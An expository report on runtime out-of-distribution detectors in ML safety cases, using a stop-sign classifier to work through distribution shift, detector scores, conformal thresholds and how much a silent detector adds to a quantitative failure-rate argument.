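# Runtime out-of-distribution detection as evidence that validation conditions still hold

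## Why a test result holds only if conditions stay the same

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data developers used to build and test a machine-learning model. An OOD detector runs alongside the model, scores how much each input differs from that data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers have proposed such detectors for road vehicles, hospital robots, aircraft and ships, mostly so that the system can act cautiously when an unusual input triggers the alarm. Some safety engineers also want to use months without alarms as evidence that their system is safe. Whether this is justified depends on how far test results still apply once the system is in use.

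### The stop-sign example

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that decides from each image taken by a car's camera whether there is a stop sign at the junction ahead. The error that counts is a miss, where the image contains a stop sign but the model reports none and gives no warning that it might be wrong. In the worst case, the car then enters the junction at speed, a failure that *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also uses as an illustration. Kläs and colleagues set the limit at 0.002, or two misses per thousand stop signs encountered. This figure is only an example, but a manufacturer would set a real limit in much the same way, by starting from the acceptable risk for the whole function and working out how much of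 it the camera component may contribute.

The manufacturer then has to justify the number in an assurance argument, or safety case, which is a structured set of claims, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power all use such arguments, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that British nuclear regulation makes them mandatory. The argument holds only where its stated context holds, as Paterson and colleagues put it. For the car, that context is public streets in Germany. Engineers call the stated conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain; Kläs and colleagues prefer "target application scope".

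To show that the miss rate is below 0.002, the manufacturer collects a representative sample of 100,000 images of stop signs from German streets, runs the model on all of them and counts the misses. If there are fewer than 149, it may claim with 99.99% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. A model whose true rate was exactly 0.002 would miss 200 signs on average, but it could miss fewer by luck. The threshold is set at 149 because such a model would miss fewer than that in less than one in ten thousand such tests.

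### What carries the number onto the road

There is something odd about giving a failure probability to software at all. Show the model the same image twice and, from the same internal state, it returns the same answer twice. Nothing in it is random in the way that the moment at which a bearing wears out is random. The chance enters through the images: nobody knows which one comes next. Dong and colleagues make this explicit in their definition of the failure rate of a classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories):

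$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $I(x)$ equals 1 if the model gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\mathrm{Op}(x)$, the operational profile, is the probability density of $x$ as the next input. The formula adds up all the inputs the model gets wrong, weighting each by how often it occurs.

A component's failure rate depends on both the model and the mix of images it sees. Roads, weather and drivers affect that mix, so the failure rate can change without any change to the software. Suppose the model misses 1 stop sign in 1,000 in clear weather and 10 in 1,000 in heavy rain. If 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain, the overall rate is 0.00145 and the component passes. At 20%, the rate is 0.0028 and it fails. A claim that the component misses 0.145% of stop signs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mix of images.

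Counting mistakes also requires the correct answer for each image. Let $x$ be the image and $y$ the correct answer, "stop sign" or "no stop sign", and let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that the pair occurs. The test result applies to the road if $p(x,y)$ is the same there as in the validation data, which is called the stationarity assumption. Kläs and colleagues break this assumption into two requirements, that the test images are representative of the intended scope and that their labels correctly reflect how images relate to intended answers. They add that the developers must not have used the test data to build the model. Dong and colleagues point out that their definition also takes successive inputs to be independent, which consecutive frames from one drive are not. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of detection methods for safety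 engineers, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe a broader version, the "closed-world assumption", under which training, test and operational data all come from one distribution.

Deployment conditions may differ from test conditions from the start, although the word "stationarity" suggests only later drift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers saved on labelling by training it on scenes from a game engine. It did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned the texture. Monitoring for change over time would not have helped unless it compared the car's images with the test images.

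Staying inside the operational design domain is also not enough for the test result to hold. A GPS receiver can show that the car is in Germany, but not that rain, dusk and half-hidden signs occur there in the same proportions as in the test set. The 0.002 depends on those proportions.

Dividing the operating domain into situations narrows the assumption that conditions stay the same. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS*, a framework for estimating failure rates from field data, that a single global failure probability rarely suits a component whose performance depends on context. They estimate a failure rate for each situation, then average the rates, weighted by a separate estimate of how often each situation occurs. For example, rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night give eight situations. If next year is wetter, only the weights need updating. The method still assumes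 that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, and a redesigned stop sign would change the rate in all eight. But readers can now see what the argument assumes and which situations have little data.

### Three ways for conditions to change

The joint probability splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The joint distribution of pictures $x$ and correct answers $y$ can be factored in two ways. In $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the first factor is the probability of a picture and the second is the probability of an answer being correct for that picture. In $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, the first factor is the probability of a kind of object and the second is the probability of a particular appearance for that kind of object. Each standard type of distribution shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other factor unchanged.

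Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The inputs look different or come in different proportions, but the correct answer for each input doesn't change. The textbook's example is a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. For the car, winter brings a low sun and snow on the signs, but a snow-covered octagon still means stop.

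Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. During an influenza outbreak, more of the people in a waiting room have influenza, but their symptoms are the same as those of influenza patients in any other month. The car would encounter label shift in a town that puts up stop signs at half its junctions. A pure label shift doesn't affect the limit in the example, because the limit is a rate per stop sign and depends only on what stop signs look like, $p(x \mid y = \text{stop})$. But misses per kilometre go up, and if the manufacturer derived the 0.002 from a certain number of stop signs per journey, that derivation no longer holds, even though the test result does.

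Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. The textbook gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States, so a translation system that picks the right word in one region picks the wrong one in another. Suppose lawmakers decided that a stop sign with a certain small plate beneath it no longer applied to cars. Pictures of that sign would look the same as before but would need a different answer. When only $p(y \mid x)$ changes, $p(x)$ stays the same, so a detector that compares only images cannot detect the shift.

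Authors use these names differently, so the formulas are a safer guide. Hodge and colleagues give the same formula for label shift, but their example is the arrival of a new class of object, whose $p(y)$ rises from zero. They also group label and concept shift together as "semantic" shift.

Real changes usually mix several kinds of shift. Kläs and colleagues list three that could take the stop-sign component out of its scope: the car crosses into France, the authorities update the sign's design, or street scenes change over the years as new buildings and new kinds of road user appear. Crossing into France changes the scenery and probably the share of junctions with stop signs. A new design changes what a stop sign looks like, and if the old design loses its legal force, the meaning of old pictures changes too. Sometimes using the model causes the change. In one of the textbook's examples,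 a lender finds that applicants who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and starts lending on that basis. All applicants then start wearing Oxfords, so the shoes no longer predict repayment.

Some shifts are harmless or even helpful. A dry summer, for example, would lower the miss rate. The shifts that matter for the argument are harmful ones, which raise the failure rate past a stated tolerance. The size of a change in the images is a poor guide to whether a shift is harmful.

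### No alarm as evidence

The proposal is to attach a detector and let it keep watch over the assumption. Hodge and colleagues give runtime monitoring exactly this job, to ensure that assumptions from design time remain valid throughout the system's life. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, defines runtime monitoring in nearly the same words and lists distribution shift among the signals to watch. For the car, the reasoning goes like this:

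1. On the validation images the miss rate was below 0.002.
2. If images and correct answers on the road follow the same distribution as in validation, the miss rate there is below 0.002 too.
3. The detector compares the images on the road with the reference images and raises an alarm when they differ.
4. It has raised no alarm.
5. So the distribution is still the same, and the miss rate is still below 0.002.

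Steps 1 to 4 can all be true while step 5 is false. The detector may be too weak to notice the change, or the change may have affected only the correct answers and not the images. The detector may also raise no alarms because it has crashed or otherwise failed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that monitors themselves fail through incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds or an interrupted service.

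Detectors are still useful, because most of them serve another purpose, which this report calls protection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes runtime monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, which catch a problem early and trigger a countermeasure. When an image looks strange, the component marks its answer as unreliable, and the car slows down, asks the driver to take over or switches to a simpler algorithm with a proven safety record. Each correct alarm helps on its own, so a detector that catches only some failures is still worth having. If it flags a third of the images on which the model would have missed a sign, a third of the misses now come with a warning.

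When the same detector is used as evidence, the absence of alarms is supposed to show that validation conditions still hold for the whole stream of images, including those still to come. If that conclusion is wrong, the car does not slow down, nobody reviews the validation result, and the manufacturer keeps quoting a rate of 0.002 when the true rate is different.

An OOD detector can be good at protecting against individual errors but bad at providing evidence that validation conditions still hold, or the reverse. Dario and colleagues, citing earlier work by Guerin and others, call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors, since models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and sometimes fail on familiar ones. This weakens protection, because the detector doesn't catch misses on ordinary-looking images. It matters much less for evidence, because the validation test already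 counted those misses in the 0.002 rate. To provide evidence, a detector must raise an alarm whenever the distribution shifts enough to change that rate. A detector that reacts to blurred frames protects against a dirty lens but may raise no alarm for years after a sign redesign. A weekly statistical comparison of road images with test images could detect a change of season, but it couldn't protect a car that went through the junction earlier that week.

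An alarm also calls for a different response in each case. Hodge and colleagues distinguish alerts that lead to a safe fallback or a call to a human operator from changes that force developers to retrain the model, revise the operational design domain and update the safety case. They stress that an unfamiliar input need not be unsafe, since a system may handle it well. However, the safety case does not cover such inputs, so it can offer no guarantee for them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, makes the related point that a distribution shift may leave operation safe and still invalidate the calibration data behind a runtime threshold. When a detector serves as evidence, an alarm therefore means that the earlier test result is no longer supported, whether or not anyone is in danger.

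Safety engineers say they have discharged an assumption when they replace it with evidence strong enough that nobody needs to assume it any more. Opinions differ on whether a lack of alarms from an OOD detector can discharge the stationarity assumption, wholly or in part. Hodge and colleagues treat OOD detection as a vital part of assuring autonomous systems. Kläs and colleagues recommend the more advanced detectors as a "last line of defense" but consider it questionable to rely on them in a quantitative argument, because nobody has a representative sample of the situations these detectors are supposed to catch. They view a simple check like the GPS position differently, because its effect can be estimated. For the car, the question is how much a year without alarms should add to the manufacturer's confidence in the 0.002.

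## How a detector decides that an input is unfamiliar

The value of a year without alarms depends on what would have set one off. Engineers build a detector in four steps:

1. They choose reference data, a set of images that count as familiar.
2. They choose a score, a formula that should give low values to images like the reference data and high values to others.
3. They compute the score on familiar images that they kept out of step 2, and set a threshold that only a small share of them exceed.
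4. In operation, the detector computes the score of each new image and raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

The aircraft-landing detector of Dario and colleagues is a simple example. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. The developers recorded how each property varies across the training images and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The detector raises an alarm if any one property of an image falls in its extreme range.

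Choosing the reference data is difficult. The same team found that only 64% of their 12,212 training images met their own stated operating conditions, and they discarded the rest. For the stop-sign car, all 100,000 validation images contain a stop sign, but on the road the car doesn't know in advance which images do. A detector that used only the validation images as its reference would flag every junction without a sign as unfamiliar, so the manufacturer needs a second sample that includes junctions with and without signs.

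### Four families of score

Many scores come from the model itself. The last layer of a classifier gives each class $k$ a number $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1. The largest share serves as the model's confidence. One score is simply the lack of confidence; another, the energy score, uses the denominator of the softmax function:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

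The softmax score depends only on the differences between the numbers the network gives each class. If "stop sign" gets 8 and "no stop sign" gets 0, the confidence is 0.9997. If they get 2 and −6, the confidence is the same, although both numbers are lower, as often happens when an image resembles neither class. The energy score is about −8 for the first image and −2 for the second, so the second image, with the higher energy, looks more unusual.

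Distance scores use the values in one of the network's inner layers, a list of numbers $z(x)$ called the features of the image. Similar images should have similar features, so an image far from all the reference images is suspicious:

$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \min_c\,(z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{neighbour}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features usually vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance divides by this variation because a step of 2 is ordinary in a direction where familiar images typically vary by 2, but unusual where they vary by 0.5. It assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to $z_{(k)}$, the $k$-th closest reference image, but it requires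 storing and searching the reference set.

Reconstruction scores need a separate network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. Because it has practised only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly:

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos points out that networks that reconstruct their input images struggle to reproduce fine detail, even when that detail has no effect on the output of the component being monitored. He therefore gives more weight to errors in the parts of the image that influence the output.

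The conformal p-value can put any of these scores on a common scale. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, train the score on one part of the familiar data and compute it on $n$ further familiar inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the calibration set. For scores where high means unusual, the p-value of a new input is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

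The p-value is the rank of the new input among the calibration inputs, expressed as a fraction. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the probability of a p-value of $t$ or less is at most $t$, even if the score is crude. A detector that raises an alarm at $p \le 0.05$ therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the image has a 3% chance of being familiar. Koutsoukos then combines p-values over time, which is a different test.

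Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao of several scores computed from a classifier's outputs. No score was best across all datasets and models, though plain softmax confidence did best overall.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the manufacturer wants a false-alarm rate of 5% and has 99 calibration images, whose six highest scores are 9.1, 8.4, 7.9, 7.7, 7.2 and 7.0. A new image scores 7.5. Four calibration images score at least as high, so $p = (1+4)/100 = 0.05$ and the detector raises an alarm. An image that scores 7.1 has five above it, so $p = 0.06$ and there is no alarm. The detector therefore raises an alarm for any score above 7.2, the fifth-highest calibration score.

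The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the manufacturer might have drawn, but the manufacturer has only one. Bates and colleagues show that, if the scores vary continuously, the actual rate for a fixed set of $n$ images follows a $\text{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$ distribution, where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For 99 images and a 5% target, this is Beta(5, 95), so nine times in ten the actual rate lies between about 2% and 9%. With 9,999 images, the range narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4%. Lower target rates need more data. Even with 1,600 images, a target of 1% may well give an actual rate above 1.5%. The error from an unlucky calibration set also does not average out over a year of driving, because every p-value depends on the same set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. Bates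 and colleagues offer an adjustment to the p-values that holds for, say, 90% of possible calibration sets, but it makes the detector slightly less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration images, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

Strange images in the calibration set do more damage, and the damage is hard to notice because they suppress alarms. Suppose the two highest scores in the example, 9.1 and 8.4, came from images that someone had misfiled from a French test drive. Without them, 97 images remain, the threshold drops to 7.0, and the image that scored 7.1 triggers an alarm. With them, the detector lets that image pass, and the real false-alarm rate is nearer 3% than 5%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually makes detectors raise too few alarms, so they miss more of the truly unfamiliar inputs. A manufacturer who treats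 the absence of alarms as evidence that validation conditions still hold could therefore be misled by a badly cleaned reference set.

The calibration images also have to be representative of familiar operation. Dario and colleagues set their limits using images of 22 runways, then tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It rejected 19% of them. Some of the rejected images were outside the stated operating conditions, but the detector also rejected about 18% of the images that had passed a separate check of the aircraft's position and attitude. That is far more than would be expected from limits of around 1% per property, probably because 22 runways are a small sample even if they supply thousands of images. The car's detector would probably have the same problem if it were calibrated on 100,000 frames from only fifty drives.

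### Unfamiliar relative to what?

So far "familiar" has meant "like the reference data", but safety engineers use "in distribution" for at least three different regions: the stated operational design domain, the region that the training data cover, and the region where the model gives correct answers. Hodge and colleagues draw these as areas inside a larger area containing everything the system could ever meet. In their diagram, the model covers only part of the operational design domain, and that part has holes. Dario and colleagues draw a similar diagram and note that, in principle, training data can also lie outside the stated domain, as a third of their training data did.

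| Input | In the stated domain? | Covered by training data? | Does the model work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese traffic sign, car built for Europe | no | no | no reason to expect it |
| Rare European sign with few training images | yes | barely | often not |
| Sign in the training images that the model failed to learn | yes | yes | no |
| Runway seen from outside the approved approach path | no | yes, before cleaning | possibly |
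| Snowy night, after training on snowy days and clear nights | yes | each part, but not the combination | possibly |

The first three examples follow Hodge and colleagues. The last adapts a question from Valentin (2022), *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, about whether a combination of two features should count as out of distribution if the model has seen them separately but never together, and still performs well on the combination. An alarm on such an input is a nuisance when the detector is used for protection. When the detector is used as evidence that validation conditions still hold, the alarm is justified if the validation set also lacked snowy nights, since nobody has measured the miss rate on them.

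Different detectors cover different regions. A GPS check covers part of the stated domain, while checks on the four image properties compare inputs with the training data. Softmax and energy scores depend on how the model processes the image, so retraining the model changes what counts as unfamiliar. Dario and colleagues would not call these scores OOD detectors. They argue that when a score from inside the model is high, nobody can tell whether the image was odd or the model misread an ordinary one. They would judge such scores by how well they predict wrong outputs, which is a separate task from OOD detection.

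Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that the written operating domain is a good guide to where a model works. People describe the domain in terms such as fog, rain and road layout, but a network processes arrays of numbers, and its weak spots may not match those terms. Their example is a piece of street art that an object detector misidentified as a bus. They propose first probing the network to map where it actually works, then designing detectors for the gaps, though they say they don't know how feasible this is.

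None of the three regions is the right reference for the 0.002 miss rate, because that rate also depends on how often each kind of image occurs. If rare signs made up 1% of the validation set, an alarm for each one on the road would be false. Checking whether individual images fall inside a region gives little information about how often each kind occurs.

### What the benchmark figures measure

Lowering the threshold detects more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. If four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3.5 and 5, the unfamiliar image scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

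Papers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The evaluator lowers the threshold until 95% of the unfamiliar images trigger an alarm, then measures the share of familiar images that also do. Because the unfamiliar images set the threshold, a different unfamiliar set changes the figure even if the detector and the familiar images stay the same. Some papers swap the roles and report the share of unfamiliar images that pass without an alarm when 95% of familiar ones do, often under the same abbreviation, FPR95.

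The choice of score can greatly affect detection. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tests several scores with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, as the familiar data. One score is how improbable an image is under a model trained to generate such pictures. Another corrects this figure for the image's complexity.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, improbability | AUROC, corrected for complexity |
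|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.165 | 0.932 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The improbability score gets 0.165 on handwritten digits, which means it usually rates a digit as more normal than a picture of clothes. The correction fixes this, but the corrected score does no better than guessing on random noise, which the uncorrected score catches every time. The improbability score averages 0.85 over all eight unfamiliar sets in the comparison. An evaluator who left out the digits and one set of Japanese characters would have reported an average of 0.996.

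Koutsoukos's result on airport images also depends on which class was held back. The familiar classes were aeroplanes and ground vehicles, the unknown class was people, and the AUROC was about 0.85. It would probably have been different if he had held back ground vehicles instead. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that, under a stricter test, the performance of detectors available at the time approached random guessing as the images became more realistic. Unfamiliar images that closely resemble the familiar ones are still the hardest to detect.

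### Why the detection rate stays unknown

The manufacturer can estimate the false-alarm rate as precisely as needed by collecting more familiar images for calibration, drawn from more drives. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on inputs from changed conditions, and, as Kläs and colleagues object, nobody has a representative sample of those.

Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the 2,212 test images, each at three strengths, and ran the same detector on all of them. Light random noise triggered an alarm on 99.8% of images, but medium frosted blur triggered one on only 19.4%, almost exactly the rate on the uncorrupted images. Yet the runway model got 39% of the blurred images wrong, compared with 20% of the uncorrupted ones. An operator watching only the alarm rate could not have told that the images had changed or that the model was making more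 errors.

A better score might close this particular gap, but no score closes all of them. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that for any score there are changed distributions on which a detector that judges one input at a time does no better than chance. This is because a score reduces a whole image to one number, so many different images share a value. Suppose there are forty equally likely road images, in twenty pairs of one day image and one night image with the same score. The detector raises an alarm for the highest-scoring pair, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. If the day images then disappear and the night images become twice as common, every score occurs exactly as often as before. The alarm rate stays at 5%, even if the model misses half the signs at night.

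The proof picks the worst case, and real unfamiliar inputs may be easier to detect. The same paper supports this only for inputs that could not have occurred before. Handwritten digits never occur among pictures of clothes, so a perfect model of the clothes would give them a probability of zero and catch them all. The bad AUROC comes from errors in the model, which better models could reduce. Better models would not solve the problem when rain, dusk or half-hidden signs become more common, because each image is still one that the validation set could have contained. Zhang and colleagues also show that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in this way, no test on single inputs can separate them without error.

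Other theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion about learned detectors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that no guarantee for a learned detector can hold for all distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) obtains guarantees only under added assumptions, for instance that unfamiliar inputs lie at least a fixed distance from all familiar ones. The car manufacturer cannot be sure that this assumption will hold, because the next official stop sign may closely resemble the current one.

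Hodge and colleagues recommend numerical detector requirements, such as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%. With enough calibration data, a manufacturer can support the false-positive rate, but the true-positive rate holds only for the unfamiliar images in the test. Even the fifteen corrupted versions of the runway images give fifteen separate detection rates. To combine them into one, the developers would need to know how often each corruption will occur in flight, and the detection rate for changes that nobody thought to test.

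## What a silent detector adds to a quantitative safety argument

The manufacturer can measure how often its detector raises false alarms, but not $d$, the share of real changes it would catch. Kläs and colleagues work out where $d$ enters the argument for the stop-sign limit of 0.002 and how much a good detector could add to that argument.

### Counting everything outside the scope as a failure

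Each stop sign that the car meets lies either inside the intended scope or outside it. Signs in France lie outside, and so do German signs of a new design that appeared after the test. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that the next sign lies outside, the probability that the car misses it without warning is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p(\text{miss} \mid \text{in})\,(1-p_{\text{out}}) + p(\text{miss} \mid \text{out})\,p_{\text{out}}$$

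The test images give an upper limit, $p_{\text{test}}$, for the miss rate inside the scope. They give none for the miss rate outside it, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model misses every such sign:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1-p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

This is pessimistic, because French stop signs are also red octagons with the word STOP on them, and the model would probably recognise most of these signs. But the manufacturer has no figure for the proportion the model would recognise.

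It does need a figure for $p_{\text{out}}$. Kläs and colleagues would estimate it from records of where the fleet has driven, from recorded images and from how often the authorities have changed traffic signs in the past. Statistics alone rarely settle it, so they add expert judgement, which should be pessimistic enough to match the confidence the argument claims. The estimate rises with time, and in their example it reaches 0.0005, or one stop sign in 2,000. Testing must then show a miss rate of at most

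$$\frac{0.002 - 0.0005}{1 - 0.0005} \approx 0.0015$$

On 100,000 test images, that allows roughly 105 misses instead of 148.

A detector reduces the last term of the bound. If it flags a share $d$ of the signs outside the scope, and the car handles every flagged sign safely, only the remaining share still counts as a failure:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1-p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}\,(1-d)$$

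Engineers may be able to prove that an alarm hands control to a safe fallback. However, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes alarm thresholds calibrated by testing as empirical operating evidence, which complements verified monitor logic without providing a formal guarantee.

The detector in the example is a GPS check. Half of the signs outside the scope are there because the car has left Germany, and the check catches 99% of those. It catches none of the others, such as a redesigned sign in Hamburg, so $d = 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.495$. The requirement on testing relaxes to

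$$\frac{0.002 - 0.0005 \times 0.505}{1 - 0.0005} \approx 0.00175$$

Kläs and colleagues themselves get 0.0025 because they also include a separate failure detector, which marks individual answers as doubtful on ordinary German streets. In their example, it catches 85 of about 200 missed signs in the test set, and from this they claim a detection rate of at least 30% with 99.99% confidence. The manufacturer can measure this rate because the test set includes misses inside the scope.

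| What the argument includes | Highest miss rate that testing may show |
|---|---|
| The car never leaves the scope | 0.0020 |
| $p_{\text{out}} = 0.0005$ | 0.0015 |
| $p_{\text{out}}$ and the GPS check | 0.00175 |
| $p_{\text{out}}$ and the failure detector | 0.0021 |
| $p_{\text{out}}$, the failure detector and the GPS check | 0.0025 |
| The same, if 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

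In this example, a perfect out-of-scope detector would raise the permitted rate from 0.0015 back to 0.0020, and the GPS check already achieves half of that 0.0005 gain. Labelling errors matter more. If one test label in a thousand is wrong, the permitted rate falls by 0.001, because Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label hides a miss. That is four times the gain from the GPS check. A manufacturer with these figures would do better to recheck its labels than to buy a better detector.

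The GPS check covers a smaller share of $p_{\text{out}}$ as changes it cannot detect accumulate. Suppose that after some years new signs and new kinds of street scene account for 0.00125 of encounters, while border crossings still account for 0.00025. Then $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.0015 and the GPS check covers only a sixth of it. Even though the receiver works as well as it did on the first day, $d$ drops to 0.165, and testing would have to show a miss rate of about 0.00075.

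The bound also doesn't account for a wet winter in Germany. Rain is inside the scope, so more of it raises $p(\text{miss} \mid \text{in})$, which neither $p_{\text{out}}$ nor $d$ measures.

### Why the GPS check gets a number

Kläs and colleagues give learned detectors no credit in the sum, which amounts to setting $d$ to zero. Their reason is that developers cannot measure an absolute detection rate when their only representative sample is of familiar inputs.

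The GPS check avoids the problem because the manufacturer has named the change it is supposed to catch. Fleet records show how often cars cross the border, and engineers know how often a receiver gives a wrong position, so the estimate doesn't depend on what French streets look like. The condition *public streets in Germany* is partly about position, which the receiver measures directly. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls such a quantity a scope factor. It describes a software wrapper around the model that compares scope factors with the stated limits, calculates the likelihood that the current input lies outside them, and combines this with a separate estimate of how much poor input quality adds to the uncertainty.

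A learned detector can fail even when the boundary of the operating domain is explicitly defined. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* that if the domain is the city of Munich, standard learned detectors are unlikely to tell whether an image comes from Munich or from another German city. They advise developers to describe the domain by things that images show, such as weather or the features of pedestrians, which a GPS receiver cannot detect.

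Other proposals rely on $d$ in the same way, even without a symbol for it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a statistical certificate for a model's failure rate within a tested range of disturbances. If conditions leave that range, for instance in extreme weather, a runtime monitor is meant to trigger a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The failure rate over a year of driving then depends on how often conditions leave the range and how often the monitor detects this.

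### Attempts to justify a detection rate

Several groups have tried to estimate a number that Kläs and colleagues refuse to give. They all need a substitute for the missing sample of changed conditions.

The easiest substitute to produce is a set of deliberately spoiled images. SafeML, which Kläs and colleagues cite as an example of an advanced detector, collects a batch of inputs and measures how far their distribution lies from that of the training data. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), some of whom work at the same Fraunhofer institute as Kläs, turn this distance into an expected error rate in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*. They assemble batches with a share of out-of-scope images that rises in steps from none to all, record the distance and the model's error rate for each batch, and fit a curve. In operation, the system measures the distance and reads the error rate off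 the curve. For the car, this estimate could replace the assumption that the model misses every sign outside the scope.

The out-of-scope images come from corrupting familiar ones, or from a class that the developers left out of training. The curve is therefore right if the error rate changes with distance for real departures as it did for the corruptions. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, the institute fitted the curve for traffic signs on images with effects such as blur and fog. Ten batches of ordinary signs then scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers between 0.88 and 1.00. In a second trial, a person detector trained on a general photo collection (COCO) scored about 0.44 on German-style street scenes (Cityscapes), against 0.15 or less on its own data. House numbers are an easy case because a traffic-sign model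 cannot classify them correctly. The 0.44 for street scenes would be useful only if the detector got about 44% of them wrong, and the institute does not compare the score with the actual error rate.

Cheng and colleagues propose collecting real out-of-scope data instead. They require every input the detector accepts as familiar to lie inside the stated operating domain, and would test this on everything a fleet records over, say, a year. The cars must carry the final sensors and also drive outside the domain. This is practical if the manufacturer first sells the camera for driver assistance, which owners use wherever they like, and later upgrades it to automated driving within a restricted domain.

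That would give the manufacturer a sample for estimating $d$. If the fleet recorded 300 independent out-of-scope situations and the detector caught all of them, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of such situations. The claim would cover only the mixture of situations that occurred that year. That mixture would probably include France and snow, but it would not include a sign design introduced three years later.

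If we assume how large a change will be, theory gives a lower bound on $d$. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) shows how using several scores together can prevent the worst failures. Suppose a detector computes two independent scores, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when their sum is high. A change that raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so at a false-alarm rate of 5% the detection rate is also 5%. If the detector instead tests each score separately, with a correction for testing twice, it catches the same change at least 17% of the time. It catches a change that raises either score by 3 at least 85% of the time.

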